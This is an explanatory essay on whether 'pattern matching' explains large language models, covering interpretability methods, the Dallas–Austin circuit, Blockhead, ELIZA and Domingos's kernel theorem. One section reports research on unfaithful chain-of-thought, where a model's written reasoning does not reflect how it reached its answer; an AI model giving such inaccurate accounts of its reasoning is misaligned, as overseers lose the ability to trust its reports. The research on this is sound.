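# Can "pattern matching" explain what large language models do?

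## How a language model produces text, and what explaining it means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. Engineers train it on very large collections of writing instead of writing its rules by hand. Once trained, it can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Some researchers credit it with a kind of reasoning, while others hold that it only matches patterns in its training text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports no consensus even on how to settle the dispute.

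Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024, and the model continued with "Austin". One explanation is that the model reasoned that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Another is that it matched patterns. "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near each other in writing about Texas, so a model trained on such writing could produce "Austin" without first identifying the state. Both explanations predict the same output, so we can't tell from the output alone which is correct.

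Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, made a careful version of the second observer's case in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that someone who types the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in public text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. He thought people should look at how a system built on a language model works before they use words such as "belief" or "reason" to describe it, but he did not claim that such a system could never deserve those words. His advice applies equally to people who deny that a model reasons.

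Better performance has not ended the argument. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) describes both the gold medals that reasoning models had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a critique by Apple researchers, who reported that the accuracy of such models collapses under surprisingly simple conditions. How a model reaches its answer matters more on harder problems than on the Dallas question, but a correct answer still doesn't show how the model got there.

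### From text to the next token

Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. In Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu examined in *MicroLens* (2026), each vector holds 2,560 numbers. At this stage "Dallas" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma-3-4B, and each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them.

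A layer has two main components. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a mixture of information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector at "it" take in information from "class". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each setting the proportions in its own way. The second component is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function.

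Those fixed numbers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The numbers the model computes on a particular prompt are its activations. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. "Austin" is the first word the model produces after the Dallas prompt, so if the model used Texas as an intermediate step, it did so in its activations.

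### Training, and reasoning written out

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token. The training program shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log P(actual next token), which is zero when the model gives that token a probability of 1, about 0.7 at a probability of one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

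Posttraining makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, then adjust it towards responses that human raters ranked higher. Researchers disagree about how much this changes the model. Shanahan held that a model tuned in this way still models the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly altered, while Millière and Buckner count the later stages as optimisation for new functions. Shanahan was writing before reasoning models existed. These go through a further training stage, commonly with rewards for correct final answers, in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

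This written-out text is a chain of thought. Since each new token joins the input for the next forward pass, the model can store partial results in the text and so solve problems whose steps depend on one another and do not fit into a single pass. But the chain may not show how the model reached its answer. Zahedi and colleagues checked this on 400 questions that Gemma-3-4B answered step by step. They used a "lens", a method that translates a vector inside the model into the words it most resembles, to look for the final answer in the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Among the 258 questions that the model got right, the answer was already the top word in 89 to 92% of cases that needed one fact, and in 39 to 43% of those that needed two. A plausible wrong answer was the top word in at most 5%. For puzzles about arranging objects in order, the right answer was there beforehand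 in only 5 to 7% of cases, so the model apparently worked those out as it wrote. The researchers did not test whether altering the early answers changed the model's output, so the model may not have used them.

Outright inconsistency is rarer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports rates of unfaithful reasoning between 0.04% (Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking) and 2.17% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) in that year's frontier models. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its argument when given a logically equivalent version of the same geographical question. These low rates do not establish that the written steps produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, who teaches at New York University and also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, put the chances that training rewards faithful chains of thought at "not very high", according to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

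The training data also determines what counts as a new problem. Generalisation is success on inputs that the training data did not contain. It is in-distribution when those inputs are similar enough to the training examples, by some suitable measure, and out-of-distribution when the training data contained few or no examples like them. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages verbatim but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so literal lookup cannot explain everything they do. A more careful sceptic therefore says that models succeed in-distribution and fail out-of-distribution. To test that claim, an experimenter has to control the training data. In one such experiment, cited by Millière and Buckner, models trained only on sentences with the subject directly beside its verb still made the two agree when many words separated them. For a commercial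 model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell whether a question about Dallas is in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

### Reading, removing and copying internal states

Because behaviour alone so often fits both accounts, researchers also examine activations. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Suppose the property is grammatical number, which a model needs to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". The experimenter records the activations at one layer for many sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then does well on sentences it was not trained on, information about number is present at that layer.

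A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. Experimenters train the probe to exploit anything that correlates with the label, whether or not the model's later layers do the same. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a linguistic property from models trained on tasks for which it was of no use. In a synthetic version of the test, models encoded a property even though it was random noise with respect to their task. A successful probe therefore identifies information the model might use, and only an intervention, a change to the model's internal state, can show whether the model does use it.

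The bluntest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part of the model, or erasing some information, and observing how the output changes. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing number information from the activations impaired the agreement of verbs with their subjects, which is good evidence that the model had relied on it. More recently, researchers in the Netherlands and the United States tested 17 language models on a puzzle about continuing sequences such as AAABAAA. The models could still solve it after the researchers switched off the attention heads whose activity most resembled human brain recordings. According to ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026), removing 12.5% of the heads from a different group reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random. The random comparison matters because removing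 an eighth of any network's heads may do some damage. Ablation shows that the behaviour depends on a part, but not what the part contributes.

Patching is a more specific method, in which the experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal state from one run into the other. Zahedi and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-4B with the Dallas question and the same question about Oakland, which is in California. When they copied the vector at the city's position from the Oakland run into the Dallas run at layer 24 or below, the answer changed. From layer 25 on, copying that vector had no effect, and copying the vector at the last position began to change the answer instead. By then the relevant information had moved to later positions in the sentence.

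They also made a narrower edit, replacing only the component that read as one state with the component for another. This edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs when made at the city's position, but in at most 8% when made at the last position, where the lens showed "Texas" just as clearly. On the Dallas question, the edit at the last position made the model output "California" instead of a capital. Although "Texas" was readable at both positions, the model computed the capital only from the city's position, a difference that no probe or lens could have revealed.

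With such interventions, researchers can identify a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that is causally responsible for a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced one for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found groups of activations that they labelled "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", among others. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" group with its California counterpart led the model to output "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route, so each observer was partly right in this case.

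Their method works on a simplified stand-in for the model and gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a reason not to generalise from a single success. Still, the two-step route seems to be more than a chance finding. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated version of the analysis recovered the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, and suppressing that step lowered the probability of the correct answer.

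### What there is to explain

Someone who asks why a model behaves as it does may want to know why it produced a particular output, why it succeeds in some cases and fails in others, or why training produced a system of this kind. The circuit for the Dallas prompt concerns a single output, so it doesn't show how the model will do with Tampa or Zurich.

Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on such questions, and it answered correctly for 25 of 46 American cities and 30 of 51 cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich. A two-step process that sometimes missed its second step would produce these errors, while a direct association between city and capital gives no obvious reason to expect them. The evidence from cities outside the United States is mixed. At the last position, the capital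 became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as one would expect from a memorised shortcut. Yet swapping the model's representation of the country at the city's position redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. The swap is stronger evidence than the order in which the capital and country became readable, although an edit may also force a model down a route it would not otherwise have taken.

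Why training produced such a system is a separate question. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can look for evidence in the training data and in snapshots of the model as it learns. Thousands of chess games in the data would explain why the model can produce plausible chess moves, but would not show what it computes when it produces one. Similarly, a count of web pages that mention Dallas and Austin together could help explain where a shortcut came from, but could not show whether the model used it on a given occasion.

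Even a question about one output is incomplete until it names an alternative. Theorists of contrastive explanation hold that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is something that did not. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) illustrates this with a hiring decision. Why an employer hired one candidate rather than nobody is a different question from why the employer hired that candidate rather than another, and a good answer to one may be useless for the other. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies the idea to language models by asking why a model predicts one token instead of a specified other. The model predicted "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the activations at the city's position carried information about Texas and not California. That information doesn't explain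 why the model predicted "Austin" rather than a word that names no capital. The explanation for that is the part of the circuit that promotes the names of capitals, since the model completed the sentence with something else when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed it.

Each of these answers rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the cause had been absent or different. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes counterfactuals, which concern another cause, from foils, which are other outcomes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites an objection from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanation is entirely contrastive and adds that older theories of explanation could accommodate contrasts anyway. Whether or not he is right, it is enough here to require that an explanation of a model's behaviour show why one thing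 happened rather than another, and what would have happened if something had been different.

Both observers of the Dallas example can meet the requirement if they are specific. If the model used Texas as an intermediate step, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If it used only a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin", the same replacement should leave the answer as "Austin". Saying only that the model matched patterns, without naming them, is compatible with either result.

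## What "pattern matching" can mean, and when it says nothing

Programmers used the term "pattern matching" long before language models existed, and it now covers procedures that have little in common. Some are so limited that a single conversation could show that a system does more. In its widest sense, the term covers using any regularity at all, and it is hard to think of a conversation that would be evidence against that. Whether "it matched patterns" explains the answer "Austin" depends on which procedure the speaker means.

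### From stored conversations to any regularity

The simplest procedure is to look up a stored answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, in which programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly, then store the list in a machine. When a user types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead. All its replies make sense, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

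Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Either way, a complete table could produce any sensible conversation, so only its size or its internal workings could rule it out. Its size is enough, because if each speaker had a thousand sentences to choose from, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible twenty-sentence conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any table that fits in a real computer therefore has gaps, and a system that replies sensibly where the table has no entry is not using the table. Language models routinely do this, since much of what they write appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner add that the models' capacity to memorise is limited.

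An n-gram model stores counts of short word sequences instead of whole conversations. With n = 3, it estimates the probability of a word w after the words u and v as

P(w | u, v) = count(u v w) / count(u v),

where count(u v w) is the number of times the three words occur in that order in the training text. Such a model has no access to anything before u. After "The keys to the cabinet" it looks up "the cabinet", exactly as it does after "The key to the cabinet", so it must give "are" the same probability in both cases. A model with n = 5 would still have "keys" in range, but not in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall". Increasing n soon stops helping, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of them.

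An n-gram account therefore predicts errors when a verb is far from its subject. But the models that learned agreement from adjacent subjects and verbs still got it right when many words came between them. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky raised a related objection to the statistical models of his day. According to Millière and Buckner, he argued that such a model could treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical.

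Templates have slots, so they can handle words the programmer never anticipated. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist, worked largely this way. In one of Block's examples, the user types "You don't agree with me". This fits the template "you … me", where the gap can hold any words. The program copies the words in the gap, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock opening to produce "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It also ranks its keywords. "My father is afraid of everybody" contains both "father" and "everybody", but "father" ranks higher, so the program replies "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

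The "you … me" rule doesn't depend on what the words in the gap mean, so it works equally well on "You don't glorp with me". It also goes wrong in predictable ways. A program that always changes "you" to "I" would turn "the man who hates you" into "the man who hates I". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private, but according to Block, people who set out to explore its capacities were rarely fooled for long. The templates explain both facts, because they produce sensible replies to the things people usually type to a psychiatrist, and nonsense or evasions when someone types something else.

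Interpolation is an even looser term. In statistics it means making predictions for inputs that lie among the training examples, such as estimating the temperature at two o'clock from readings at one and three. Extrapolation means making predictions beyond the examples. In Millière and Buckner's terms, sceptics who expect models to fail out-of-distribution hold that the models interpolate between memorised examples and cannot reliably extrapolate. This claim rules out reliable success far from the training data, but only once someone has specified how to measure distance. The Dallas prompt and the Oakland prompt differ by one word but have different answers, while "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and "the city where the Texas legislature meets" share hardly any content words but have the same answer. Which questions require extrapolation therefore depends on whether we measure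 distance by shared words or by meaning.

In the broadest sense, a pattern is any regularity. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg's idea that a language consists of patterns ranging from the specific to the general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed idiom, "jog ___ memory" has a slot that accepts "her" but not "envelope's", and "Lisa bought Mary a book" fills in a template made only of a subject, a verb and two objects. This series has no obvious end, since the form of a valid argument is also a pattern, and so is the procedure for long multiplication. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then essentially everything their experiments found in language models is pattern matching.

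### Who says that models match patterns

The best-known image comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system that strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Other people have since applied "stochastic parrot" to much newer models and used it to mean different things. Zimmerman and colleagues set aside the original phrase and state a strong thesis that people often take it to imply, that patterns among symbols, such as which tokens occur together and surface syntax, are enough to explain what models do. This thesis is specific enough that it could be false, and they argue that it is, citing experiments in which models followed written rules for invented languages.

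Millière and Buckner also name Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) and Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) among the critics who attribute the abilities of language models to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. This grouping is loose, since Mitchell and Krakauer's paper mainly surveys the arguments on both sides. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as holding that real thinking operates on algebraic principles, meaning rules that apply to whatever is substituted for their variables.

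Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a more elaborate version in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They argue that LLMs only appear to perform abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause, such as from a wet lawn to overnight rain. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened oil and then choose the battery. In their view, the model is only reproducing the form that explanations take in its training text, so they describe it as having a stochastic core and an abductive appearance. They restrict the claim to models that work by predicting tokens, which include the reasoning models current when they wrote.

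Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found that models could often recover the sense of a passage after most of its content words had been replaced by nonsense. They call this pattern matching, but they regard pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence, not a substitute for it. They also cite Cosma Shalizi, who distinguishes deflationary comparisons between language models and compression ("just X?!") from inflationary ones ("you can do that with X?!"). Both attitudes are compatible with the same description, so the disagreement between the two camps must have another source.

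### The argument that the widest sense is empty

The case against the widest sense is short.

1. An explanation of a behaviour must make some other behaviour less to be expected.
2. In its widest sense, "pattern matching" fits every regular relation between inputs and outputs.
3. So it fits everything that a model gets right and everything that it gets wrong, and explains neither.

The first premise needs some care, because a good explanation may be compatible with every outcome. The hypothesis that a coin is fair is compatible with a hundred heads in a row, but makes that result extremely improbable. Observing evidence E gives us no reason to become more or less confident in a hypothesis H only if E is equally probable whether H is true or false, so that P(E | H) = P(E | not H). Physicists explain some improbable events, such as the decay of one particular atom in a given minute, by a law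 that made the event improbable. But that law also predicts how many atoms in a large sample will decay, and a different count would be evidence against it, whereas the widest sense of "pattern matching" supplies no probabilities.

An account can also be informative because of what it implies about the inside of a system, even if it implies nothing about the system's behaviour. The claim that a machine, like Blockhead, looks up its replies in a complete table fits every sensible conversation, but anyone who opened the machine could discover that the claim was false. The widest sense of "pattern matching" implies nothing about the inside either, because the machine would be using some regularity whether researchers found a table, a set of templates or a procedure for drawing valid conclusions.

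The second premise is very nearly true. "Pattern matching" excludes programs that choose their words at random, but nobody in this dispute thinks language models do that. If the patterns must also be learned, the phrase excludes programs whose rules an engineer wrote by hand, and it implies that a model's answers depend on its training data. Floridi and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained only on astrology, which would give astrologically plausible answers. This dependence helps explain where a model's opinions come from. But it is compatible with both sides' views, because a person who had only ever read astrology would probably give the same answers, and so would a machine that reasoned flawlessly from what it had read.

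"Pattern matching" describes Gemma-3-4B's behavior both when it names the right state capital and when it matches the wrong pattern and answers "Florida" to the question about Tampa. The two-step hypothesis is more useful because it predicts that "Florida" is a more likely mistake than "Georgia" or "Miami".

### Dormitive virtue and the stimulus

Molière made fun of explanations like this in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep, and they are delighted when he answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue." The phrase means a power to cause sleep, so he has only told them that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

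The candidate's answer has some content. It attributes the patient's sleep to the opium rather than to expectations or the time of day, and it implies that the next dose should work too. But it does not explain why opium, unlike tea, has this effect, or how to prevent it. Chemists and pharmacologists worked out both by isolating morphine, finding the receptors it binds to, and finding other drugs that block it by occupying the same receptors. "The model matched learned patterns" has about as much content as the candidate's answer. It attributes "Austin" to something the model acquired in training, but does not specify what that was or what would have changed the result.

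Chomsky's 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, is a closer precedent, because the terms he objected to had once been precise. In Skinner's laboratory, a stimulus was something like a light the experimenter switched on, and a response was something like an animal pressing a bar. Skinner extended these terms to speech. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's account was that subtle properties of the painting controlled the response. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked whether a friend remembered last summer's camping trip. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the stimulus before the animal responds, but Skinner could have found a suitable stimulus for each of these remarks only after hearing it. The word "stimulus" still sounded scientific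 when applied to speech, but it could no longer be used to predict anything.

The same charge applies to "similarity", which is supposed to explain how responses to old situations extend to new ones. Every new sentence is similar to some old sentence in some respect. Chomsky held that speakers recognise a new sentence because a grammar they have internalised generates it, not because it matches a familiar one "in any simple way". The word "simple" matters, because if matching may be arbitrarily complicated, then checking a sentence against a grammar is also matching. A linguist who writes down the grammar risks being wrong in a way that someone who appeals to similarity does not, because the grammar may generate sentences that speakers reject.

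"Pattern" has become vague, as "stimulus" did. It was precise in ELIZA, where Weizenbaum wrote each template before anyone typed a sentence. With a language model, people usually name the pattern after seeing the output, if they name it at all.

### What defenders of the phrase can say

One defence is that a classification can be informative without explaining any particular output. It is informative to learn that a whale is a mammal, and likewise to learn that a language model matches patterns and so doesn't work like a pocket calculator. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out that a calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because its procedure doesn't depend on the particular numbers, whereas people's arithmetic is slow and does depend on them. The distinction is sound, but ELIZA, the standard example of a pattern matcher, followed explicit rules, so "pattern matching" cannot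 in general mean the opposite of following explicit rules. If the speaker means that a model's procedure depends on the content it is working on, that narrower claim can be tested, because accuracy should then vary with the names and numbers in a problem when its form stays the same.

Critics also say that the phrase predicts brittleness, and superficial changes to a task can indeed make a model's performance collapse. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a model that solves arithmetic word problems phrased in one way but struggles when the phrasing changes, which suggests that it learned the template of the question rather than the arithmetic. That is good evidence for a claim about templates, but "pattern matching" in the widest sense does not predict brittleness. A model that had learned the arithmetical regularity would also be matching a pattern, and rephrasing would not affect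 it. The prediction comes entirely from the word "shallow". Brittleness also has other possible causes. Millière and Buckner use cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to warn that a system may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Anyone who predicts brittleness should therefore say beforehand which changes should affect performance and which should not.

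The best defence of the phrase "pattern matching" is that people who use it mean something narrow and would explain it if asked. This is often true, and narrow debunking explanations can be excellent. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. "He is only copying" fully explains his performance. It also implies that he would be helpless against a single opponent, with nobody to copy from. An explanation of language models as pattern matchers could be as good. For example, someone could define pattern matching as swapping fragments of text that have always been interchangeable in the training data, then work out which questions such swaps could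 answer. But the explanation would then come from the definition rather than the phrase, and its defender would have to give it up if models answered questions outside that range.

### A narrow premise and a wide defence

An argument about pattern matching fails when it uses a narrow sense of the term to reach its conclusion and a wide one to defend it. Suppose a critic says that a model only matches patterns, meaning templates from its training text, and so cannot solve a problem whose wording departs from them. When the model solves one, the critic replies that it must have matched a deeper pattern. Both statements may be true, each in its own sense, but no single sense makes both true and still supports the conclusion that the model is limited. Matching a deeper pattern doesn't support that conclusion, because the pattern might be the correct method for solving the problem.

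Floridi and colleagues' replies to objections are each plausible, but together they leave it unclear what a model would have to do for its success to count against their view. One objection is that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks. They reply that a model may have learned patterns people find unintuitive, and that occasional superiority is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns. Another objection is that models often produce incoherent text. They reply that stochastic pattern matching can pick up incorrect patterns, and add that the imitation of reasoning becomes more convincing as models improve. The same article also makes narrower claims that a model's performance could refute, such as the claim that people adapt to a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist where a model may fail.

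A critic who changes the meaning of "pattern matching" after a failed prediction, for example from template matching to interpolation, may be learning from the evidence rather than equivocating. Scientists revise hypotheses all the time. The revision is honest if the critic states the new meaning before the next test and gives a new argument for the conclusion that the old meaning supported.

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake. If "pattern matching" covers any regularity, marveling at what it can do is as uninformative as complaining that a model does nothing else. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas risk making this mistake when they write that it is "patterns all the way down". Their argument is stronger when they propose a process. Each grammatical construction in a nonsense passage leaves many meanings open, but together they leave far fewer, and a familiar fragment such as "88" beside "884"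 suggests American football and narrows the options further. If this proposal is right, removing the numbers from the passage should make the translation worse.

### "Humans do it too"

A common response to the charge is that people match patterns too. This response can succeed or fail independently of the argument about emptiness. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas support it with experiments on adults. Nearly all the participants could correctly say what makes a number even, but they often took numbers like 798 to be odd. They also agreed that any three-sided polygon is a triangle, but when asked to pick the triangles from a set of pictures, they left out scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length. Some insisted that those were not really triangles.

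These results give "pattern matching" a fairly narrow meaning, which is judging things by their resemblance to typical examples. Judging this way should cause more mistakes with 798, which has two odd digits, than with 246, whereas both numbers would be equally easy for a procedure that looks only at the last digit. If people reason, and do so partly in this way, then the fact that a system judges by resemblance does not show that it isn't reasoning.

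The fact that people also judge by resemblance does not establish that language models reason. People and toasters both obey the laws of physics, but that doesn't mean toasters think. A stronger argument would have to show that models judge by resemblance in the same way as people and make the same kinds of mistake, and even the evidence from supporters of the comparison is mixed. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think the general process is "a very human one", but they also report that models seem to get more out of nonsense text than people can, and the researchers don't know why. People can also work around their own limits. For example, anyone can tell that 798 is even by looking at the last digit. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas treat such methods as tools that extend a pattern-matching mind, like written numerals and diagrams. Someone who shares Marcus's view could equally treat them as evidence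 that the mind follows rules.

Block considered the argument in 1981, when he asked what he would say if people turned out to process information as his machine, Blockhead, does. He wasn't sure, but he thought none of the plausible answers would hurt his case, and he was content to rest it on the empirical claim that people do not work that way. He could do so because Blockhead's procedure is so narrow. It searches a table of conversations, and "humans do it too" is a false factual claim about that procedure. In the widest sense of "pattern matching", the claim is true, but we learn no more about people from it than we do about models.

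### Neural networks as kernel machines

A theorem seems to offer what the phrase has lacked so far, a precise sense in which all neural networks match new inputs against old ones. It comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is a program that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them. Its output for an input x is

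y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, the number aᵢ is the weight given to an example, b is a constant, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. (The general form allows a further function to be applied to the result.) Engineers usually choose K in advance. A common choice treats inputs as similar when they are close together, with the similarity falling off quickly as they move apart.

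Gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, by repeatedly adjusting its weights in whatever direction most reduces the error. Write f(x) for the network's output and ∇f(x) for its gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight went up slightly. Two inputs have similar gradients if the same adjustments would push both outputs in the same direction. Domingos multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, adds up the products, and then accumulates the result over the whole of training:

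K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt.

He calls this the path kernel, because it depends on the path that the weights take during training. The theorem is that, as the learning rate ε (the size of each adjustment) goes to zero, the trained network's output approaches

Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here b is the network's output before training, and aᵢ is an average of how strongly the error on example i drove the adjustments during training, weighted by that example's similarity to x. In the proof, each adjustment is made to reduce the error on the training examples, and it changes the output for a new input x only to the extent that the gradient for x lines up with the gradients for those examples. The final output is the initial output plus the sum of these changes.

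The theorem holds for any architecture if the output is a differentiable function of the weights, the error measure is also differentiable, and training is by gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) derive a version for steps of ordinary size, with an additional error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Domingos extends the proof to training on random samples of the data but leaves further variants of gradient descent as an open problem, and developers of large models generally use such variants. The theorem, as he states it, also doesn't cover the later stages in which a reasoning model learns from rewards for its own answers.

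The network is also only "approximately" a kernel machine because the numbers aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos points out. In an ordinary kernel machine, they are the same for every input. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence of aᵢ on x difficult to interpret. They prefer an exact but more modest result from one step earlier in the proof: at each moment of training, the rate at which the network's output is changing is a kernel machine.

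Domingos describes kernel machines as simply memorising the data. He thinks the theorem explains why networks become unreliable away from their training examples, and it leads him to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations. If he is right, "it's just pattern matching" is close to a mathematical truth about neural networks.

A very small model shows why these conclusions don't follow from the formula alone. The model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its output is w times x. It is trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give 6. Gradient descent brings w to 3, so for the input 5 the trained model gives 15. The theorem applies exactly, and all of the 15 comes from comparing 5 with the one stored example. An ordinary kernel machine with the same example and a kernel that depends on closeness, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²), also gives 6 for the input 2, but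 for the input 5 it gives 6 × e⁻⁹, or about 0.0007. Both machines compare the new input with the old one and weight the old answer by similarity. The only important difference between them is how they measure similarity, yet the first continues the straight line far beyond its data while the second drops almost to zero.

In a neural network, that measure depends on the architecture and on everything that happened in training. Domingos notes that inputs can be far apart in the ordinary sense but close together according to the path kernel, like the peaks of a sine wave. A network that had memorised a multiplication table and a network that had learned to carry digits would both satisfy the theorem, with different kernels. Inferring from the shared formula that neither network can have learned a method would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Saying that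 a prompt resembled certain training passages according to the path kernel doesn't explain why a model answered "Austin", because it leaves the original question unanswered until we also know why the prompt resembled those passages and not others.

The theorem becomes useful when someone works out the kernel for a particular network. Courtois and colleagues did this for small networks, and in simple cases the kernel helped them understand the predictions. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the network failed on shapes too different from its training examples, which they attribute to the limits of comparison with stored examples. Their claim covers one kernel and one kind of problem, and it would have been weakened if the network had succeeded on the unfamiliar shapes. Someone making a similar claim about the Dallas prompt would have to say which passages the model treats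 as similar to it, and what should happen to the answer when "Dallas" becomes "Oakland".

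## Describing the material, the training goal or the mechanism

Domingos's theorem holds both for a network that has memorised a table and for one that has learned a method, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The same limitation applies to the claims that a language model is only matrix multiplication and that it only predicts the next token. Both are roughly true of Gemma-3-4B, whether it reached "Austin" by way of Texas or by a memorised link.

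"It is matrix multiplication" is a substrate-level description, which covers what the system is made of or runs on. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a forward pass consists largely of multiplying vectors by the grids that hold the model's weights. "It predicts the next token" is an objective-level description, which covers what developers trained the model to achieve. A mechanism-level description is more specific. For example, activations at the position of "Dallas" might carry the name of the state, and later layers might use them to make "Austin" more probable. If the model had instead memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, this description would be false, but the other two would still be true.

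### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought that to understand a system that processes information, we need to know what problem it solves and why (the computational level), what representations and procedures it uses (the algorithmic level), and how something physical carries them out (the implementation level). One of his examples was a cash register, which adds prices. Addition is the right operation because the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods are entered. The register might work in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors, so we can know that it adds without knowing which number system it uses.

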